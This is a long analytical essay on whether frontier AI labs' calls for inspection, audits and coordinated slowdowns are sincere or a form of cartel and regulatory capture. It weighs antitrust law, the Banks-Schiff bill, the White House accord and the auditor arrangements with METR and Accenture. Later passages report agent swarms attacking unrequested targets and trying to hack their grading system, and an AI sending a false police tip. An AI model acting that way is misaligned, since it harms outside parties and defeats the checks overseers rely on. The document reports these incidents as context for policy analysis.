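Zack Kass, who once led OpenAI's efforts to bring its products to market, should know more about a lab's motives. He told a conference in Australia that the frontier companies "want to pass cartel-like policy" and would use it against open-source models. But in the same speech he gave two other reasons for their new interest in safety: the companies are so unpopular that "they need a win", and the risks turned out to be larger than they had expected. Either would explain support for inspection without any plan to exclude competitors. Kass now works as an AI adviser, so inspection would cost him little directly. Cheap open models benefit the kind of clients he advises, but a barrier would raise the value of any OpenAI shares he has kept.

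Erick Erickson, the author of the Alpena News column, points out that Amodei's essay asks for audits but not legal liability for harm. An audit is a fixed cost, which a large company absorbs more easily than a startup. Liability grows with the use of a product, so it would cost Anthropic much more than a startup. An incumbent that wanted a barrier to rivals would make the same choice as Amodei. But one large judgment could bankrupt a startup too, and compensation after a catastrophe doesn't prevent it, so someone worried about safety could also prefer audits.

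Under a compute threshold, a developer below the line doesn't need approval, so the barrier would affect startups that grow large enough to cross the threshold. Erickson gets this wrong when he writes that if approval depended on model size, Anthropic would clear the threshold and startups would not.

### Why an agreement to slow down could work like a cartel

In an ordinary cartel, competitors agree to sell less so that they can charge more. In the earlier example, two firms have unit costs of 10 and the price is 100 − Q. When they compete, each sells 30 units at a price of 40 and earns 900. If they agree to sell 22.5 units each, the price rises to 55 and each earns about 1,013. Their costs have not changed, and the whole gain comes from their customers.

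AI labs compete largely by releasing better models. If they agreed to train or release new models less often, they could sell their current ones for longer and spend less on the next ones. A slowdown would also favour whoever was ahead when it began. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently ahead, while granting that Amodei's concern may be genuine. Thompson (2026) likewise argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that the labs may be sincere about slowing down and would still find the extra time strategically useful. The US government has treated an agreement on the pace of technology as an antitrust matter before. In 1969 it sued the big American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled.

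A cartel is vulnerable to firms that stay outside it. Suppose the example has three identical firms, each earning about 506, and two of them agree to act as one. Those two sell less and the outsider sells more, so its profit rises to 900 while each cartel member earns only 450. But if the outsider has to leave the market, the remaining two can earn 1,013 each. This gives Ferguson's suspicion a firmer basis, because an agreement to slow down is far more profitable when combined with a rule that removes the firms outside it. Even a rule that only kept the outsider from selling more than its original 22.5 units would let the two members earn about 570 each, more than the 506 they earned without an agreement.

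Many AI companies, including the Chinese labs, could stay outside a cartel. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that one will form, partly because Mark Zuckerberg does not want to join.

The labs answer the cartel charge by saying that any cooperation would be limited. Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver", and he wants the US government to mediate the discussions or at least enable them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start working to reassure the public. He later added that no company or country should gain too much power by dominating the AI race. Erickson finds Amodei's request incriminating, arguing that Amodei wants the government involved only because the talks would otherwise break the law. But someone who sincerely thought the race was dangerous, and knew that competitors cannot legally agree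 to end it, would make the same request.

Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI. They built their complaint from the companies' public statements, as Stan reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). As customers, they would pay the higher price whether or not any rival left the market.

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. They judge most others under a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Safety might not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and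 dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful.

Amodei's case depends on the claim that competition makes AI riskier, since he blames commercial incentives for a race to the bottom. The EU's antitrust chief takes the opposite view, according to the Law360 headline *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### What the Banks-Schiff bill would exempt

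Seven weeks before Amodei's essay, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Senator Schiff's office presented it as a defence against distillation, in which a developer copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, and against other threats to national security. The text goes well beyond distillation. It would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law:

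- Companies could exchange information or assistance about a listed AI security risk, in good faith and exclusively to deal with that risk.
- They could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI, exclusively to reduce such a risk. Before acting, they would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction.

The listed risks are theft or weaponisation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran; help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks; damage to critical infrastructure; loss of people's ability to oversee AI or shut it down; dangerous self-improvement; and vulnerability to break-ins. The word "exclusively" allows an "insubstantial part" of the conduct to serve other purposes. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove its good faith and purpose.

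The problem the bill addresses seems real. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones that were already public. Lawfare suggests this may have been because they feared scrutiny from regulators. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors advised the bill's sponsors, quotes testimony from the head of the labs' industry forum that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation. The article also acknowledges that a coordinated limit on releases could resemble a restriction of output and might be illegal per se.

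A trade association quoted by Senator Banks's office (2026) says that the bill "does not excuse anticompetitive conduct". That fairly describes the part on sharing information, which expressly rules out price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and exchanges of price information. The bill has no such list for agreements to delay. Companies would still have to show that they were acting for security, but the text does not automatically disqualify a delay that also divided up a market.

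Other terms favour the companies, which would have to notify the Justice Department but would not need its approval. The notices would be secret, so a startup or a customer might never learn of an agreement that harmed it. Once the companies had proved their purpose, the department could stop them only by showing that the agreement would probably increase security risks overall, and harm to competition, however large, would not be enough.

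The bill does not create an inspection regime. It requires no audits, and two labs that agreed to delay their models could not force a third to join them. A Just Security article argues that small developers would benefit too, because they can least afford lengthy legal reviews. This is plausible for sharing information but less so for agreed delays, since a company far behind the frontier has little that the leaders would want it to delay.

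Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One warned of a long history of industries setting "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". The bill's supporters answer that guidance would not protect companies from private lawsuits. The Trump administration has criticized the labs' broader request for an exemption, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

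### Lobbying together is already legal

The labs need no exemption to lobby jointly for an inspection law. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, competitors may petition the government together even for laws that would hurt their rivals. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws against truckers, partly through front groups that concealed who was paying. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply. In *Pennington*, the coal case described earlier, the large coal companies and the union had also lobbied the Secretary of Labor for a higher minimum wage at firms that sold coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer. The Court held that such lobbying was lawful "even though intended to eliminate competition". So even if Gomez proved everything he alleges about the labs' motives, their joint campaign for inspection would still be legal.

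The doctrine does not protect a sham, such as a series of baseless legal complaints filed only to tie up a competitor. It also does not protect a private agreement merely because the parties lobby for a law on the same subject, and a judge may admit their lobbying as evidence of the agreement's purpose. If the labs agreed among themselves to slow down, asking Congress to require a slowdown would not excuse them.

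Companies that use a private standards body to exclude rivals also risk being sued. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a model electrical code that many governments adopt. They packed a private association's meeting with new members and won by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not lobbying protected from antitrust liability. According to Information Age, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body for frontier AI that might be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation. Labs that used such a body to keep out a competitor's product could face a similar lawsuit.

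### Where the argument depends on motive

Gomez's main evidence that the labs use fear as a pretext is that they would benefit, but a sincere company in the lead would benefit too. The strongest part of his case is his objection to letting a few companies write the rules, because it would hold even if Amodei were sincere. People who believe their own methods are the safest will tend to write rules that suit those methods, and smaller firms that work differently will find the rules harder to meet.

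Gomez assumes that companies that ask for rules will get to write them. The leading companies disagree about how much power inspectors should have, so legislators will have to choose among their proposals and could reject them all. When Gomez calls the companies "commercially aligned", he assumes they agree without showing it.

Miller's claim about the ten-person startup concerns only the effect of inspection, not the labs' motives. The claim depends on what the tests would cost and whether the startup would have to take them, and he assumes the answers to both. Amodei wants smaller companies exempted, so Miller would need to show that the exemption would fail in practice or that startups would soon outgrow it.

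Good intentions are no defence to a cartel under ordinary antitrust law, but the Banks-Schiff bill would make the legality of an agreed delay depend largely on why the companies agreed to it. Suppose a lab sincerely wanted to slow down for safety, but its executives also knew that a pause would save a lot of money on training and preserve their lead. A court would have to decide whether those commercial reasons were "insubstantial", probably by reading internal documents that discussed both safety and commercial advantage.

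## The case that leading labs want weak oversight they can control

Some critics who accuse the labs of regulatory capture fear that inspection will be cheap and lenient, and that the labs will choose their own inspectors. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Tom Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, wants some assurance that the labs will decide in the public interest. Unlike Gomez and Miller, who worry that inspection would shut out small developers, these critics worry that it would not restrain the large ones.

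### Cheap inspection as insurance

A company can want weak inspection for purely commercial reasons, because it may prevent stricter inspection. Take the earlier example of two firms that each earn 900, and suppose a strict law would add 6 to both firms' unit costs. Each would then earn 784. A mild voluntary scheme that adds only 1 would leave each with about 880. If the firms see a 50% chance of the strict law, each would earn 842 on average without the scheme. The mild scheme is worth joining if it cuts that chance to below about 40%.

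Weak inspection that heads off a stricter law can benefit a company without hurting its rivals. Both firms bear the same cost and both gain, but the public loses if the stricter law would have been worth having. A company that wants a barrier needs inspection to be expensive for its competitors, while one that wants insurance against a stricter law only needs it to be cheap for itself. It may even want its competitors to join, since legislators are more likely to leave an industry alone if all of it has signed up. If insurance is the motive, objections should come more from safety campaigners than from startups.

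Both charges are therefore hard to make against the same rule. If an auditor will approve almost anything for a small fee, a ten-person startup can pay the fee too. The charges are compatible only if the rule costs the leaders little and everyone else a lot, which might happen if a law copied the leaders' existing practices. Large labs already write safety frameworks and employ people to test their models. A law that required both would change little for them, while a newcomer would have to write a framework and hire testers. The same law could also be weak, because inspectors who looked only at the paperwork could miss a dangerous model.

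Weak rules can also do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and specialist firms that adapt it for particular uses. In the model, a weak safety standard that binds only the specialists can make the final product less safe than having no standard at all, while suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance. The model is a simplified game, and nobody has measured the effect in the AI industry. But the result suggests that labs should not be given light duties because their customers have to obey the law.

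### Research on industry influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts from academia, government and civil society about industry's influence on American AI policy. They count a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. They list high barriers to entry as a possible outcome, but the experts worried mainly about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others.

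In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts described agenda-setting, in which companies steer what policymakers discuss and which standards and measurements they use. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. Of the 15 mechanisms that Wei and colleagues list, the one that matters most for inspection is the capture of private organisations that do a regulator's work, such as auditors and standards bodies.

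These numbers reflect what a small group of informed outsiders had noticed, mostly before the labs' 2026 proposals. They do not measure how often each mechanism operates or how well it works, and different experts might have given different answers. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture serve their own interests, and that caution applies equally to Cohere.

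Abeba Birhane and co-authors (2026) derived 27 mechanisms of capture and analysed 100 news articles. Other researchers can reread the articles and dispute the classification, which they cannot easily do with confidential interviews. But journalists favour conflict and scandal, so the share of articles that mention a mechanism is a poor guide to the share of decisions it affects. A quiet meeting that changes one clause of a bill may never reach the news. Reporters can also establish that a company lobbied without establishing that the lobbying changed the law, or changed it for the worse.

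*Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, argues that companies can use safety techniques, including model evaluations, to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. This kind of influence requires little lobbying. A lab that designs the accepted test for dangerous abilities also decides much of what counts as passing. The paper explains how this could work, but it cannot show why a company developed a particular test. The same test might both protect the public and keep regulators away, and the lab's engineers might care only about protecting the public.

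Metcalf (2025) argues more generally that safety rules are prone to capture. This is plausible for AI because the labs know far more about their models than officials do, and because voters don't see the disasters that inspectors prevent, so they cannot easily tell a strict inspector from a lax one. This is a reason to be suspicious of any scheme before examining it, but not a way to tell which schemes the industry has captured. It also applies just as well to the powerful agency that Anthropic says it wants.

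### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The most important test of this argument so far is the accord that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026 with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. The text, which Trump published on his social network, is two pages long, and one of those pages contains only signatures.

Mascellino describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep the models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all of them and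 make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies pick the auditors and would normally pay them too. The White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, said that each company would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and Mascellino's account lists nobody outside the company as receiving the findings.

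Under the accord, as in financial auditing of listed companies in the United States, a company's board chooses the auditor and receives its reports. But the accord lacks the outside checks that apply to financial audits. Investors can read the financial auditor's opinion, and a separate oversight board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal, sets auditing standards and inspects the audit firms.

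It originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies agreed to some on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can also meet every deadline even if it hires an auditor a month before it sets the minimum standards the auditor is to apply.

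The accord also sets no penalties. It creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The Federal Trade Commission might still sue a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor, because it can sue companies that deceive their customers. Ferguson, the commission's chairman, distrusts the labs and is a vice chair of the federal task force that agreed on the deadlines. But a false-advertising case would not help much if a company hired a real auditor and ignored what the auditor said.

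The government has used other powers more forcefully. In June it effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by subjecting them to export controls. They became available again after the government worked with the company on security (Fortune, 2026). In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and had interacted improperly with government websites. The White House responded that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional" for companies (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). So the labs do not control all the oversight they face, but the part they don't control depends largely on what officials decide in each case. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" after the White House kept its framework for testing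 models private (Fortune, 2026).

The accord's design is close to what one would expect if companies wanted light oversight to protect them from stricter rules. Even Meta, which objected to review before release, could sign it. But the design is much weaker evidence about what the other companies wanted. VandeHei and Allen write that Trump has no interest in new regulation, so the labs could not have got a strict law from him by refusing to sign. If he would have chosen a light-touch scheme without industry pressure, the accord is not capture under Wei and colleagues' definition, even if it suits the companies.

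After the signing, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). A company that wanted the accord to substitute for law would have had more reason to agree with Sacks. The accord's text mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, and Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If that board could choose auditors or see their reports, the accord would be considerably stronger.

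### Paying one's own auditor

An auditor whose clients can dismiss it has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence of how much this matters is a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The plants normally chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. The researchers found that these auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

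The researchers randomly selected a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

AI auditors may face even stronger pressure to please the companies they audit. An auditor in Gujarat who lost one factory could find another, but only six companies have signed the accord, and a firm that specialises in frontier models has few other potential clients. It would also be harder to show that an AI auditor had been too generous. Pollution is easier to measure, and a second inspector can go back to a chimney and take another reading, whereas AI auditing still has no agreed standard.

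Of the five developers that Pielemeier and colleagues compared, Anthropic gave the most detail on keeping assessors independent, and it proposed assigning them to companies at random, one of the Gujarat remedies. This counts against the charge that Anthropic wants inspectors it can control. But Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment together with central payment and repeat checks, so their experiment does not show that it would work without them. Even randomly assigned assessors might be lenient if they all hoped for other work from the labs.

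OpenAI's proposal is vaguer on this point. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law and found that its obligations, which include outside audits, are presented as a list but are really a sequence "with unstated prerequisites". The blueprint has more detail on overriding state laws than on the institutions that would assess the models. A company might write such a document to escape serious audits, or because it had not worked out the details.

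*Both eyes open* (2023) studied markets in which private regulators compete to oversee AI companies. It concluded that incentives that set regulators against the companies would do harm, and that some other incentives would fail to attract good regulators. An auditor needs the company's cooperation to understand a model, and paying auditors for every fault they found could make companies hide more.

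### Google's proposed regulator

Google published its own plan in June 2026, proposing a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, or FARO (Pielemeier and colleagues expand the name as Federal AI Regulation Organization). FARO would set safety standards for the most advanced models, and independent members and industry representatives would govern it. The industry would fund it and a federal agency would supervise it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*.

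Before releasing a "significantly more capable" model, a developer would certify to FARO that it had met its obligations. The developer would make and vouch for that decision itself, rather than wait for someone else to grant a licence. Google presents this as an alternative to giving officials discretion to block a release. Self-certification can still be effective, since people fill in their own tax returns and can go to prison for lying on them. Its effectiveness depends on whether anyone checks the certificates and what happens to a developer whose certificate turns out to be false.

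Google's plan calls for fairly light checking. Kent Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, wrote that the proposed body would verify "independent, voluntary audits". Pielemeier and colleagues note that the plan also gives audited companies three procedural protections. Because the audits would start from a company's own stated process, a company that promised little would pass them easily. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, suggests that the federal government hold every covered developer's safety framework to minimum standards. An auditor could then fail a company for having a poor process as well as for not following its stated one.

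Hassabis, who runs Google's own AI lab, seems to want something stronger. Less than three weeks after Walker's post, he proposed a standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is an industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Three days after Hassabis's proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan also based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

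Industry funding does not always produce a weak regulator. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join the industry-funded FINRA, which can fine or expel them. But its history also supports the critics. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, for failing to police Nasdaq dealers who had kept the gap between buying and selling prices artificially wide. The SEC found that the dealers had too much influence over the association and made it promise to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. A public supervisor with real power eventually corrected the industry regulator's failure, but investors had been overpaying in the meantime.

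FARO would have a public supervisor too, so it would probably be stricter than the accord. How much stricter would depend on whether the agency could reject FARO's rules, overrule its decisions and act against a developer directly, and on the split between independent and industry members. If the largest developers controlled most of the votes, the plan could subject them to only weak inspection while creating a barrier for everyone else.

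Google wants a special regulator for catastrophic risks from frontier models, and would leave the harms of widely used AI products mostly to existing law. A critic in Tech Policy Press argues that Google is helping to decide "what counts as an AI problem", which is the agenda-setting that Wei and colleagues' experts described. Still, any law about frontier models has to draw such a line, and where to draw it is a question about risk that Google's interest doesn't settle.

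### The defence of self-governance

The companies and their allies have a serious argument, based partly on speed, that private oversight would work better than a government agency. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) that governments move much more slowly than AI and have little money to spend on new kinds of regulation. They proposed a market of private regulators instead. Walker likewise calls Google's plan a "nimble way to keep people safe without impacting progress".

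The companies also say they have good reason to take safety seriously without a law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Zuckerberg, at the signing of the accord, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said, "Safety is how trust is earned." A lab that depends on selling to banks and hospitals has a lot to lose from a public failure. But its incentive is to prevent the harms that customers would notice and blame on it. Competition may still push it to take a small risk of a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

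Another defence of the labs' position is that the government could abuse its control over inspectors. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues against a regulator that the White House controls, and for independent standard-setting and auditing. The worry is reasonable. ARI writes that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models using unspecified criteria, and a president with that power could favour some companies or punish others. But while this is a reason to keep inspectors independent of politicians, it doesn't justify letting the companies choose them.

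The same goes for speed and expertise. A public body could hire private specialists, pay them from a levy on developers and assign them to labs, with little loss of expertise. Some kinds of checking may also be impossible under self-regulation. *Beyond Training* (2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI models in use under four arrangements, from domestic law to industry self-regulation. It judged a mechanism structurally impossible in only three of the eighty combinations, all of them under self-regulation.

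In 2023 seven American companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden. Some of these called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, O'Brien and Miller reported. The 2026 accord is more specific about what the companies must set up, and it now has dates, but it still lets each company choose its auditor and specifies no penalties. Three years after the first commitments, the United States has no federal inspection regime, though some of the companies may have seen voluntary promises as a step towards law.

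OpenAI accepts much of the critics' principle, saying in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* that important choices about AI should be made "through democratic processes". Noah's warning and Karpf's question about who should set the pace at the frontier are then more about how much to leave to the labs than about whether to consult them. Wei and colleagues think some industry involvement is desirable because companies have technical knowledge that regulators lack. Congress could take the labs' advice on how to test a model without letting them decide who does the testing, who sees the results or what happens when a model fails.

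## The case that support for inspection is sincere, or worth accepting whatever its motive

Defenders of the labs can answer both groups of critics by arguing that the labs want inspection because they think their technology is dangerous. Or they can set motives aside and argue that a good rule is worth adopting whoever profits from it. The argument for sincerity rests largely on Anthropic. Its chief executive has explained his reasons at length, and the company has adopted some of its own proposals before any law required them.

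### What Amodei asked for, and why

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airliners. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release only if the tests showed an unacceptable danger from one of these risks, and Amodei wanted safeguards against favouritism by officials. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

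Before this, Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency, meaning that companies should publish their safety procedures and test results. Amodei explains that nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law would probably have made companies work on the wrong things. He says this has happened repeatedly with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance effort. He changed his mind because of Mythos. A model that good at finding security flaws could threaten banks and infrastructure, and he thought biological risks might follow soon.

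In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that new models should have to pass safety tests, some of them run by outsiders, before their release. Anthropic was then a small company well behind OpenAI, so it had no lead for inspection to protect. It has since become the leader, and a cynic would point out that it began asking for binding rules once it had a lead. Amodei's testimony asked for something similar before then, which makes it better evidence of sincerity than anything he has written since, though an ambitious company might have been thinking ahead.

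By September Amodei had two new worries. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the system grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He wanted the labs to slow down and spend the time on safety, with embedded evaluators to confirm that they did. In 2023 he had seen little point in a slowdown, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He also promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". Critics can read that promise as an admission of a commercial motive, but someone trying to persuade reluctant competitors would make it too.

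The November essay turned the plan into principles for legislation. Amodei wants developers to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and host embedded evaluators. He also wants some way of pacing frontier AI development as a whole, and a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. A developer would have to wait after training a frontier model before using it to help build the next one. He proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters reporting that Parekh (2026) relayed in *AI*.

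Two other provisions weaken the critics' case. Erickson complained that Amodei wanted audits but not liability for harm. Yet Anthropic (2026) had already written in its June framework that complying with a federal law should not give a company immunity under state law. The November essay, as quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), repeats the point and adds that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas. A company that wanted inspection as insurance against stricter rules would have asked for a federal law that shielded it from lawsuits and overrode the states. Still, Amodei is defending the liability companies already face, not asking for more. Fifty sets of state rules might also be harder on a startup than on Anthropic, unless the states exempted small firms.

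### His answer to the charge of capture

In August, the investor Gavin Baker told Amodei on X that regulation would concentrate AI in the hands of a few companies and politicians, and that the alternative was to distribute it widely. Amodei called this a false choice. He wrote that Silicon Valley oversimplifies by treating regulation, regulatory capture and concentrated power as the same thing, and that whether regulation concentrates power depends on what it contains. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, and that a court can seem stuffy and elitist but protects vulnerable people much better than a mob does.

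The comparison helps him only if the institution is fair, which his critics deny. Courts protect the weak partly because neither side chooses the judge, but Anthropic chose METR.

His point about how the proposals are designed is harder to dismiss. He says Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. The state laws it has backed exempt small developers, and the tests it wants would be stricter for frontier models than for models some way behind the frontier. He adds that the slowdown Anthropic prefers would restrain only the very best models and let everyone else catch up. He wrote, "This hurts the business interests of the frontier labs."

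He seems to be right about the waiting period, at least. Suppose a leader is three months ahead and has to wait 60 days before it can use its newest model in research. A follower whose models don't advance the frontier doesn't have to wait, so it can close much of the gap. An ordinary regulatory moat favors the leader instead. Once the follower caught up, it would have to wait too, which would make it harder for any company to pull far ahead. Testing is different, because a leader's tests don't help a follower, and small developers lose their exemption just as they become serious competitors.

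### What Anthropic has done at its own expense

Anthropic already bears some of these burdens. Besides METR, it has brought in SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and it says it is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, it can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic kept more control over the assessment of its own research speed. METR disclosed that Anthropic could redact anything in that assessment that was not already public.

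METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey that METR considered weak evidence. Anthropic still gave METR more access. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

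METR also saw a private version of that report. Anthropic had publicly written that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company privately thought AI might well have passed that factor. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Without an outsider's access to the private version, the public would probably not have learned of the difference.

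Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the arrangement gives only the appearance of oversight. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at the labs, and the free model use that METR accepts is worth real money. Most importantly, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. METR's small staff and social ties are reasons to doubt that it can do the job, but they are weak evidence of why Anthropic invited it in. Anthropic's freedom to cancel does bear on motive, because a company gives up less when it can take back its promise.

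The largest sum involved appears in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), where both companies say they expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. They may not end up spending that much. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so the partnership may bring Anthropic customers as well as scrutiny. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. By going first, it will have a large influence on those standards.

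The delays may have set Anthropic back more. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei called this "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on better models.

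Outsiders can't easily tell how much a six-week delay hurts Anthropic. Only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started, it can use the chips for other work in the meantime, and it benefits if nobody steals its weights. OpenAI has also held back, pausing training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

Amodei is fairly open about what his company gains from behaving well. In his "Race to the Top", a lab uses market pressure to spread good practices. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers sometimes have the same effect. But if safety attracts scarce engineers and cautious customers, some of these sacrifices would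 make sense even for a company that cared only about profit.

Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of the November essay, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Investors may have thought the delay was trivial, expected rivals to have to follow, or bought for unrelated reasons. A few hours of trading isn't enough to tell which, but the rise gives no sign that shareholders saw the delay as a serious sacrifice.

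### How much a voluntary step reveals

Economists who study signalling hold that a sacrifice reveals a person's motive only if someone with a different motive would not have made it. A warranty, for example, suggests that a car is sound because the seller of a bad car would lose money on repairs.

By this test, volunteering for inspection is a weak signal of sincerity if the company expects a law to follow. In the two-firm example, a lab that volunteered alone at a cost of 2 per unit lost about 78, but it gained 124 under a rule that also added 10 to its rival's unit cost. If these are yearly figures and the rule would last five years, a purely selfish lab would volunteer for a year if doing so raised the chance of the rule by at least about 13 percentage points. A well-publicised example could plausibly do that. But if the rule cost both firms the same 2 per unit, the lab would lose from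 the law as well as from volunteering, so selfishness would not explain its choice. The strength of Anthropic's signal therefore depends on how much inspection would cost its competitors.

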